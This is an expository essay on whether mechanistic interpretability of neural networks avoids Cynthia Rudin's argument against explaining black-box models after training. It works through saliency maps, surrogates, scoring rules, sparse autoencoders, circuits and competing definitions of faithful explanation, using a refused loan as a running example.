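# Does mechanistic interpretability escape the case against explaining black boxes after training?

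## Black boxes, explanations and reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out, from their internal numbers, the steps that lead from input to output. Because it starts with finished networks that nobody designed to be readable, it may be open to an argument that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made about two years before the field had its name. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop pairing a model nobody can follow with an explanation added afterwards, and should instead use models that people can follow in the first place. Whether her argument applies to mechanistic interpretability depends on what one means by an explanation and on some facts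 about how networks are built.

### Two kinds of black box

Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are, or if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. Her example of a secret function is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret the model perfectly well if the company published it. Some models are both secret and complicated, and she thinks one reason is that companies have a motive to make secret formulas long, since outsiders could reconstruct a very short one from its outputs.

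An analyst at least knows which variables go into a complicated model that is open to inspection, and can study its parts, but may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Mechanistic interpretability requires access to the network's internals, so it might remedy complexity but not secrecy. For example, it cannot help a defendant whose score comes from a formula that the vendor will not disclose.

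### One refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application. The applicant missed a payment last spring, uses 60% of her credit limit, and opened her oldest account nine years ago. The bank's model, a neural network with dozens of inputs, estimates her probability of default at 31%, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%.

The bank could give her a saliency map. For each input, software computes how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly, then ranks the inputs by the result. Here it might rank credit use first and the missed payment second. That ranking holds for her exact application and may not hold for any other. With images, the same calculation highlights pixels, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Rudin objects that a saliency map doesn't show how the model uses the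 information it depends on.

The bank could also fit a surrogate, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, generates many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear formula with a few terms to those outputs. The applicant might learn that, for applications close to hers, a missed payment adds about ten percentage points to the predicted risk. That is useful, but the ten points are a coefficient in the surrogate, and the network may compute its outputs in a quite different way. Rudin, following current usage, calls this kind of surrogate an explanation, meaning a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

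Now suppose the bank had used a short scoring rule instead, and refused anyone with three points or more.

| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 | 2 |
| Uses more than half of her credit limit | 1 | 1 |
| Oldest account under two years old | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 |

She can redo the sum. If the missed payment was the bank's clerical error, she can see that correcting it would change the outcome, as would paying down her card. She also knows what played no part, such as her postcode. She doesn't need a second model to explain the first, so nobody has to check that the two agree.

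Rudin describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM that learns rules like this from past data. It searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10, trading off fit to the data against the number of conditions. She would also accept much longer models. She imagines a lender that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred combinations of conditions is true, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. The whole model would fill pages, but the lender could show a refused applicant the one combination that applied to her, which would be an exact reason for the refusal. In each case, someone constrained the model's form before or during training. Rudin calls such models inherently interpretable, and she insists that the right constraint varies by domain.

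Real lending resembles the scoring rule more than one might expect. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b has the output

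a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This output, a, is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the error on past examples. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

One first-layer neuron in the bank's network has weight 2 on the missed payment (1 for yes, 0 for no), 1.5 on the share of credit in use, −0.1 on the age of the oldest account in years, and a bias of −1. For the applicant above, the total is 2 + 0.9 − 0.9 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. Without the missed payment, the total would be −1 and the activation 0. This neuron alone is a small scoring rule with a floor at zero, and nobody would call it a black box. The network becomes hard to understand when several hundred such neurons feed several hundred more, whose inputs are the activations of other neurons rather than payments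 and account ages. We can read every number, but we have no statement of what the ones in the middle represent, because training adjusts the weights to improve accuracy without assigning meanings to neurons.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found many that respond to recognisable things, such as curves at a particular angle or the heads of dogs. Others respond to several different things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the group's tests showed no subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

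Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, their term for a network spreading one property over many neurons, presumably to fit in more properties than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three properties if each property has its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first property is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring how far this point lies along each direction gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero correctly leaves only the first property. If the first two properties are present together, the activations add up to (½, √3/2), and the measurement for each of the two is ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as few properties occur at once. Someone who looked at either neuron by itself would see its activation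 change with several unrelated properties and would have trouble interpreting it.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Olah and colleagues' remedy was to change the unit of analysis. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which only one neuron has a nonzero weight. Features and the weights that connect them make up circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat a network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V as its nodes and weighted connections E as its edges, and formally define a circuit as a subgraph C that carries out a particular task.

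The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the standard example. A neuron that responds to curves at one angle gets its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one of these earlier detectors form a five-by-five grid of positions, and the large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues could therefore infer from the weights that the neuron detects a curve by responding to shorter pieces of curve arranged along it. To test this, they used software to optimise images to activate the neuron, and the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They concede that the real neuron has many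 smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

Researchers can intervene on a network as well as read its weights. In activation patching, a common technique, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. In the bank's network, one might copy a neuron's activation from the run on an approved application into the run on a refused one. If the refusal turns into an approval, the neuron carries information that matters to the decision. Nobody can do this with a loan officer's brain, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) treats the ability to intervene as the reason researchers can study networks more rigorously than brains.

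Saphra and Wiegreffe take their example of a mechanism from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the sequence ABABA, a model predicts B using induction heads, components that find an earlier A and retrieve the token that came after it. Even this well-known result explains only part of the process. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account would also have to cover how the model first recognises the repeating pattern, and how it then gets from the earlier B to its prediction.

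Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020, in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*. Olah, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, says that colleagues at Google had grown so sceptical of saliency maps that one dismissed all interpretability research, and that he wanted a name that would set his work on circuits apart. The distinction has since become less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of the term, from a strict one (finding causal mechanisms inside the network) to a loose one that covers any interpretability research, and they note that the gradient methods behind saliency maps are again used within the field. This report uses the term in its older sense, reverse engineering.

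### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and the network has more of them than neurons, researchers have to find those directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. For the first step, researchers have relied heavily on the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the network being studied.

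Let x be the list of d activations in one layer for one input. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list f of m numbers, one for each candidate feature, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E (the encoder) and D (the decoder) are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, the maximum applies to each entry separately, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the common version, training chooses E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over many inputs:

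L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. It adds up the sizes of all the entries of f, so training pushes most of them to zero and leaves a few at work for any given input. The number λ sets the exchange rate: a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. (Researchers also fix the length of each column of D. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D to match.)

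Each column of D is then a direction in the layer's activations and a candidate feature. To describe it, researchers collect the inputs on which the corresponding entry of f is large and look for what those inputs have in common. In the two-neuron case above, a successful autoencoder would have three entries in f and recover the three directions.

The penalty is based on the assumptions that the network's real features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe stress that the method depends on both assumptions, and that its results still need resource-intensive checking by intervention. The reconstruction is also never perfect, and how much of the network's behaviour it loses has to be measured. A further difficulty, given Rudin's argument, is that a circuit drawn between the features of a sparse autoencoder runs through a second model trained afterwards,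 whereas a circuit drawn directly between neurons is a piece of the original network.

### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

The dispute still relies on a distinction that Lipton drew before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. He noticed that papers called models interpretable without agreeing on what they meant, and he sorted the meanings into two categories, transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else we can learn from the model after training, and it includes saliency maps, surrogates, written justifications and comparisons with similar cases.

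He further divided transparency into three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation leading to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if we understand the procedure that trained it, for example because we can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. The three-line loan score is simulatable and decomposable. The bank's network has none of the three properties. It isn't algorithmically transparent because nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem.

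These labels apply to particular models, not whole families. Lipton argued that a deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later papers use his terms somewhat differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the levels as nested, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the bank labels the inputs to a three-term score only as variables 1, 2 and 3, anyone can still add up the score, but they won't know what its parts mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for a mathematical path from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights seems to meet that definition, though it fails Lipton's.

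Mechanistic interpretability aims at something like decomposability. Its goal is for a network's parts and connections to have meanings that people can state, even if nobody could work through a large network by hand. But it tries to supply those meanings after training, for a model that nobody constrained to be readable. Lipton said that his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "is not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques try to establish what a model's parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

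A circuit is a borderline case. Researchers find it after training, using methods that are not part of the model, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class all of mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, and Sharkey and colleagues use the same word for the field's current strategy. But presenting a circuit involves a much stronger claim than fitting a surrogate. Someone who fits a surrogate to the bank's network claims that its outputs match the network's, while someone who presents a circuit claims that it shows the steps by which the network reached the refusal. If that claim is true, the applicant has the model's own computation, which is what Rudin wanted her to have. If it is false or only roughly true, she has another explanation of a black box, and a more persuasive one than the saliency map.

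## Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin's argument has two halves. She claims that explanations attached to a black box fail to give people what they need, and that somebody could usually have built an interpretable model that predicts just as well. She presents her points as a list of issues, but one can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. An explanation simple enough to follow must disagree with the black box somewhere, and the people who rely on it cannot be sure where.
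2. An explanation that agrees with the black box may still use different information to reach the same outputs.
3. A correct explanation may leave out so much that nobody learns what the model does with its information.
4. People who make high-stakes decisions often have to combine a score with facts outside the database, and a black box makes that very hard.
5. A complicated model with a separate explanation gives people more chances to make mistakes and two models to troubleshoot.
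6. So an explained black box is a worse basis for a high-stakes decision than an equally accurate interpretable model.
7. For most high-stakes decisions, an equally accurate interpretable model exists or somebody could build one.
8. So, for most high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model.

Statements 1 to 5 make up the case against explanations. Statement 7 needs separate evidence, such as Rudin's argument that many different models can often reach about the same accuracy on the same data.

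### The proposed mandate and its main example

Rudin's proposed policy is narrower than her paper's title suggests. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid deploying a black box only when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Companies would have to make sure there was no transparent equivalent before selling a black box, and she suggests that selling one despite an equally accurate alternative could count as false advertising. She also offers a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She allows that some applications might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered such an application in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

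To support the mandate, statements 1 to 5 only have to show that an explained black box has a modest disadvantage, which is enough to decide against it when an interpretable model predicts equally well. (Interpretable models take more effort to build, as Rudin admits, but she thinks analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.) The case against explanations matters much more when no equally accurate interpretable model is available. People must then choose between an explained black box, a less accurate interpretable model and no model at all, and they need to know whether the explanation is merely second best or close to worthless.

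Her main example of a black box that the mandate would rule out is COMPAS, the secret risk score with more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that searches data for if-then rules. CORELS produced the list below from Florida records. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits them.

| Rule | Condition | Prediction |
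|---|---|---|
| If | Aged 18–20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| Else if | Aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Else if | More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Else | Anyone remaining | No arrest |

CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of people misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search took under a minute on these data, and Rudin reports that the resulting list has true and false positive rates, and true and false negative rates, similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County.

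The faults in these rules are easy to see. The model predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. It also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A defence lawyer could object to either distinction in court because the whole model is visible. Nobody outside the company can examine COMPAS this way. But COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, so its failure to beat three rules is little evidence that three rules could replace a neural network.

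### The fidelity dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original, and people could use it instead. Any explanation that we still need alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. She adds that if explanations are right only 90% of the time, people cannot trust them or the black box.

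This argument assumes that an explanation is a model that takes the same inputs as the original and makes its own predictions. It also assumes that the explanation is easy to follow. A printout of every weight in the bank's network would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network, and the bank would gain nothing by replacing the network with the printout.

A 10% error rate is a weaker reason to lose all trust in an explanation than it seems. Suppose the bank fits one surrogate to its whole network, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 applications. The bank has both outputs for every application, so it can identify the 100 disagreements and withhold the surrogate's explanations for them. The 900 agreements are harder to deal with, because the surrogate may have reached the same answer for different reasons. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in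 Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes the related argument that an outsider can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that more typically the explanation becomes redundant and the outsider would do better to test the decisions directly.

Agreement across all applications may also be the wrong thing to measure. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, stresses that LIME gives the most weight to the altered applications closest to the original. Its formula can therefore be badly wrong about most borrowers and still match the network for borrowers very like this one. If LIME cannot find a reasonably faithful formula, it reports that to the user. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison in which the best explanation method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. An applicant cannot tell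 from that kind of average whether her own explanation is accurate.

Sullivan suggests a test that could tell her. Let X be all of the applicant's inputs, b(X) the black box's decision, and I the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I.

The test is whether the decision stays the same when we delete any combination of the supposedly irrelevant inputs. If LIME rates the missed payment and the credit use as relevant and 20 other inputs as irrelevant, there are 2²⁰ combinations to try, about a million. A computer could do that for a small network, although someone would have to decide what value replaces a deleted input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the test. Passing it would be an achievement, but it would show only that the two remaining inputs were enough for a refusal, and the applicant still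 wouldn't know what the network did with them.

### The right output from the wrong features

Rudin uses "fidelity" to mean that an explanation's outputs match the model's, which is sometimes called behavioural faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the model. An explanation can match the model's outputs well even if none of its steps match.

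Suppose a model flags any defendant with more than three prior arrests and uses no other information. There are 1,000 defendants, 500 from a northern neighbourhood and 500 from a southern one. Police patrol the north more heavily, so 400 northern defendants have more than three arrests, compared with 100 southern ones. A surrogate that flags everyone from the north and nobody from the south agrees with the model on 400 northerners and 400 southerners, or 80% of all defendants. Yet changing only a defendant's address would not change the model's output, because the model doesn't use neighbourhood.

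Rudin thinks that ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this kind of mistake about COMPAS. She says ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model cannot follow a curved relationship with age, and the fitting procedure may put weight on race to compensate. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Her criticism undermines the claim that COMPAS uses race as an input, but it leaves open whether COMPAS treats black defendants fairly, since a score can disadvantage a group through inputs that are correlated with race.

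Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations. This seems right for a surrogate checked only against the black box's outputs. ProPublica's model could accurately summarize who gets high scores, which is worth knowing, without showing why a particular defendant got his.

### Correct but incomplete

An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the regions that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other does the same for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. If researchers print only the map for the correct label, readers see a highlighted dog and assume that the network recognised it, though the highlighting might have looked the same if the network had been wrong.

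Knowing the location is sometimes enough. Fleisher describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but LIME revealed that it was relying on the snow in the background. One could see that it would fail on other photographs without knowing how it processed snow. Rudin discusses a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the equipment and had no bearing on the patient's lungs. She says even an explained black box would have exposed this error. That may be too generous to explanations, since later experiments found that they can miss such accidental cues. Still, her example suggests that an incomplete explanation can help find faults even if it is inadequate as a reason for a decision.

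Counterfactual explanations give applicants something more definite, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt." Sullivan notes that defenders of these explanations say they cannot be false, because a program finds them by querying the black box itself. The fidelity dilemma doesn't apply here, because there is no surrogate. Rudin objects that there are usually several such explanations and the bank has to choose one. One applicant may find it easier to reduce her debt, and another to find a better-paid job. The bank doesn't know how hard either change would be for a particular applicant, and she may not know until she tries.

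### Outside information and typing errors

Rudin's remaining objections have less to do with explanations. One is that decision-makers usually have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to combine its seriousness with the score somehow. She suspects that many judges don't realise this.

A vendor could fix part of the problem by listing the inputs on every report, without revealing the formula. Deciding how much to adjust the score is harder. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just signed a contract for a well-paid job, which the bank's model has no field for. If the bank uses the points rule from the previous section, the officer can see that a missed payment counts for two points and ask whether the new job should count for as much. If the bank uses the neural network, the effect of a missed payment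 may differ between applicants, so the officer has no fixed scale for weighing the new job.

Another objection concerns typing errors. Rudin supposes that clerks filling in the COMPAS survey get 1% of the entries wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

So about 73% of the forms would contain an error. (Rudin says only that more than half would, which is true once a form has 69 entries.) The CORELS rules need just age, sex and the number of prior offences, so only about 3% of forms would contain an error (1 − 0.99³). Many of the errors would not change the outcome, but she reports that some have determined bail decisions, so two people with identical histories could be treated differently by accident.

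This is a good argument for short forms but a weaker one against black boxes, because a published formula with 130 typed entries would have the same error rate, and a neural network that reads an x-ray has no typed entries. But publishing the formula would let a defendant find the error and show that it mattered.

She also objects that an explained black box leaves analysts with two models to troubleshoot. If an explanation of the bank's network gives a large weight to an applicant's postcode, the network may be discriminating by neighbourhood or the explanation may be mistaken. An analyst has to find out which is true before fixing anything. With the points rule, an analyst who finds a postcode in the formula can remove it and refit the rule.

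### Explanations as idealisations

In the most developed reply to Rudin, Fleisher accepts that explanations are inaccurate but denies that this makes them useless. Fleisher takes the critics to argue that explanation models compute a different function from the black box and match it imperfectly, and that anything with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher grants the first two claims but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same alleged faults.

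In Fleisher's view, LIME idealises a network in the same way that scientific models idealise what they explain. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature, and it assumes that molecules never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result, and the law still helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These assumptions are far from true, but they isolate the long-run benefit of sharing. LIME similarly replaces a complicated function with a simple one, sets unimportant features to zero, and concentrates on the small changes that an applicant might make.

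*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that interpretable models are simplifications too. A scoring rule approximates the world much as a surrogate approximates a network, so it seems arbitrary to accept one and dismiss the other. Oh asks only that people test explanations and state their limits. The supporting case is a study of type 2 diabetes in which researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Explanation methods suggested that insulin-producing cell clusters lie closer to fat cells in diabetic patients. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the association statistically.

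Rudin could accept all of this as an account of science. Physicists can rely on the gas law because they know when it fails. They can add terms for the interactions between molecules, see that the terms become negligible at low pressure, and switch to another equation at high pressure. Sullivan, who agrees that falsehood alone is no defect, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption later had to be dropped. Sullivan holds that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

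Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fail by that criterion. SHAP is a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Researchers have built classifiers for which both methods hid the most important feature. Fleisher concedes that such attacks work, that different methods often disagree about the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher can still claim that an inaccurate explanation can, in principle, give real understanding. But that claim doesn't answer most of Rudin's practical case, because courts and banks have to rely on the methods that exist.

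Oh's comparison between scoring rules and surrogates also fails for the refused applicant. The scoring rule may be a poor model of who repays loans, but it gives an exact account of the refusal because the bank used it to decide. A surrogate can be wrong about both borrowers and the refusal. Only models that people can follow from beginning to end have this advantage. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that many supposedly interpretable networks have one readable layer on top of an ordinary black box. Some language models, for example, have an attention layer whose weights show how much each intermediate value counts. But an opaque network produces those values by mixing the words together, so the weights need not show which words mattered.

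Oh's defence covers scientific discovery, not decisions about individuals, and it has limits even in science. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model still describes only the model. Showing that the world works the same way requires outside evidence, which the diabetes researchers got by measuring the tissue. An applicant or a judge can rarely run such a follow-up study.

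Scientists also choose their idealisations to understand something, while a bank chooses an explanation to give to somebody else. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that many local explanations usually fit the same decision, and that whoever supplies the explanation can pick a convenient one without anyone noticing. A bank worried about a discrimination claim would have a reason to do so.

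The defence is more convincing in medicine, where doctors and their software suppliers mostly want the same thing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other studies cited in the paper found that explanations made people rely too heavily on automated advice, or made teams perform worse than they did without explanations.

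The radiology result is good evidence that an inaccurate explanation can help an expert who is able to check it. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung and form her own opinion, but a judge can't check a prediction about what a defendant will do over the next two years. The experiment also compared a black box with explanations only to one without them, so it didn't test Rudin's claim that an equally accurate interpretable model would be better than either.

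Hatherley and colleagues also observe that human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement and we rely on them anyway. That is true, but we cannot replace a doctor with an equally skilled one whose reasoning is written out in full. The proposed mandate would apply only when a model can be replaced in this way.

### Premises that need a second model

Several of Rudin's objections don't depend on her definition of an explanation as a separate model. Her husky example doesn't fit that definition because it uses a saliency map, which comes from the network itself. The table sorts her objections by whether they assume a separate model.

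| Objection | Assumes a second model? | What remains without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity dilemma | Yes | An account of the network can still be false |
| Wrong features | Yes, as she states it | An account can still name the wrong features or steps |
| Incompleteness | No | The whole objection |
| Outside information | No | The whole objection, unless the account shows how much each input counts |
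| Typing errors | No | The whole objection, if people type in many entries |
| Two models to troubleshoot | Yes | Analysts still have to check the account |

Someone who traces a circuit directly between a network's neurons isn't offering a separate model of the network, so they may avoid Rudin's form of the fidelity dilemma. Researchers have to test by experiment how closely circuits match the networks they come from. But a circuit can leave out as much as a saliency map does, and a loan officer who reads one may still not know how much weight to give a new job.

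## Whether reverse engineering counts as post-hoc explanation

Researchers disagree about whether a circuit is a post-hoc explanation, partly because they use "post-hoc" in different ways. Some use it for any explanation produced after training. Others use it for an explanation that comes from a second model approximating the first, or for one that matches the model's outputs but not the computation behind them.

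"Post-hoc" can mean that an explanation is produced after training, that it relies on a substitute for the model, or that it is checked only against the model's outputs. All three meanings apply to a LIME surrogate for the bank's network and none applies to the three-line points rule, so comparing only surrogates with scoring rules doesn't require choosing between these meanings. A circuit is produced after training, but whether the other two meanings apply depends on how researchers found it and what they checked.

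### How Rudin uses the word

Rudin describes explainable machine learning as creating "a second (posthoc) model" to explain a black box, so there "post-hoc" means that the explanation comes from a separate model. Elsewhere she says that the explanations given by an image classifier, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, are not post-hoc because they are "the actual computations of the model". That reason makes sense only if a post-hoc explanation does not give the actual computations. She also criticises a credit-scoring competition whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, and there she objects to the explanation coming late.

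Her examples rarely separate these properties, but cases that do are easy to find. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, whose work is the main philosophical defence of mechanistic interpretability as a category of its own, give one in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They point out that every network has at least one perfectly accurate explanation, a record of each calculation it performs on a given input. For the refused applicant, the record would contain the line 2 + 0.9 − 0.9 − 1 = 1 for one neuron and continue through hundreds of others. It is made after training, but it involves no second model and every line is true. It doesn't help the applicant because it is too long.

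Explanations from a separate model aren't always post-hoc. Madsen and colleagues don't count systems as post-hoc when researchers train the explanation model together with the model it explains, because the predictive model adapts to the explanations during training. But in these systems the explanation model often learned to encode the answer in the explanation, and so became part of the black box.

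Even a surrogate can represent the original model's computation correctly. If the bank's model were a plain weighted sum, a linear surrogate with a term for every input could recover the weights exactly. The applicant could then learn from the surrogate what the bank's model did, even though the surrogate is a separate model built after training.

Rudin's fidelity dilemma concerns second-hand explanations, and her warning about wrong features concerns explanations based only on a model's outputs. Neither objection applies just because an explanation comes after training. The timing still matters indirectly, because nobody shaped the network to have a short, accurate explanation, and it may not have one.

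### Matching outputs and matching steps

The difference between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness is clearest in a case where the outputs always agree. Suppose part of the bank's network works out the larger of two percentages, the applicant's credit use this month (*a*) and last month (*b*). It does so with a neuron that compares the two months:

b + max(0, a − b)

A researcher studies the network and concludes that it computes this instead:

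a + max(0, b − a)

If the applicant used 60% of her limit this month and 45% last month, the network computes 45 + 15 and the researcher's formula gives 60 + 0. The two formulas agree for every possible pair of months, so the explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness. But the comparing neuron's activation is 15 in the network and 0 in the explanation. Switching that neuron off lowers the network's answer to 45, while the explanation predicts no change.

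Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stricter standard explanatory faithfulness. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and xᵢ the model's activations at layer i. An explanation E must supply its own predicted activations sᵢ for each layer. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that, for inputs from D,

sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer i.

This definition applies only to explanations precise enough to produce numbers. "The network looks for missed payments" gives no sᵢ, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that somebody could in principle run as a program. The definition also makes faithfulness a matter of degree and ties it to a set of inputs, so an explanation that fits last year's applicants might fail on this year's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set no threshold for a close match, and they accept that both the right precision and the way to measure it depend on what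 the explanation is for.

Taken literally, the formula is a little too weak. One could train a separate surrogate for each layer to predict that layer's activations directly from the loan application. Even if all the predictions matched, the surrogates would not describe how one layer produces the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude this case elsewhere in the paper by requiring that an explanation also match the model's causal structure at each stage, which matters at least as much as matching the activations.

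An applicant doesn't always need a mechanistically faithful explanation. Both formulas above correctly show that the bank looks at her worse month, and only an engineer who wants to edit the network has to know which formula the network uses. But she does need a faithful explanation when one with the wrong steps would also give the wrong inputs. For example, a defendant is badly misinformed if the explanation cites his neighbourhood when the model actually counted his arrests.

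### The case for a third kind

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the production of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system that uses it. The bank's network outputs a 31% risk of default, but the refusal also depends on the bank's 25% limit and perhaps on a loan officer. In a chatbot, the language model gives a probability for each possible next token. Other software picks one and may run searches or call further models. People deal with the whole system, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that a model-level explanation may account for little of what a complicated system does.

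An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. Their example of an explanation that fails this test is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation describes causes and effects, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. The ten percentage points that LIME attributes to a missed payment may likewise correspond to nothing in the network.

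A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every step from cause to effect. For example, a heated rod expands because its atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. Saying only that metals expand when heated cites a law but omits those steps. The definition also excludes correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks, and statements of purpose, such as saying the heart exists to pump blood.

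An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that a test could contradict, according to *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). The researcher's formula for the two months was falsifiable, and switching off one neuron refuted it.

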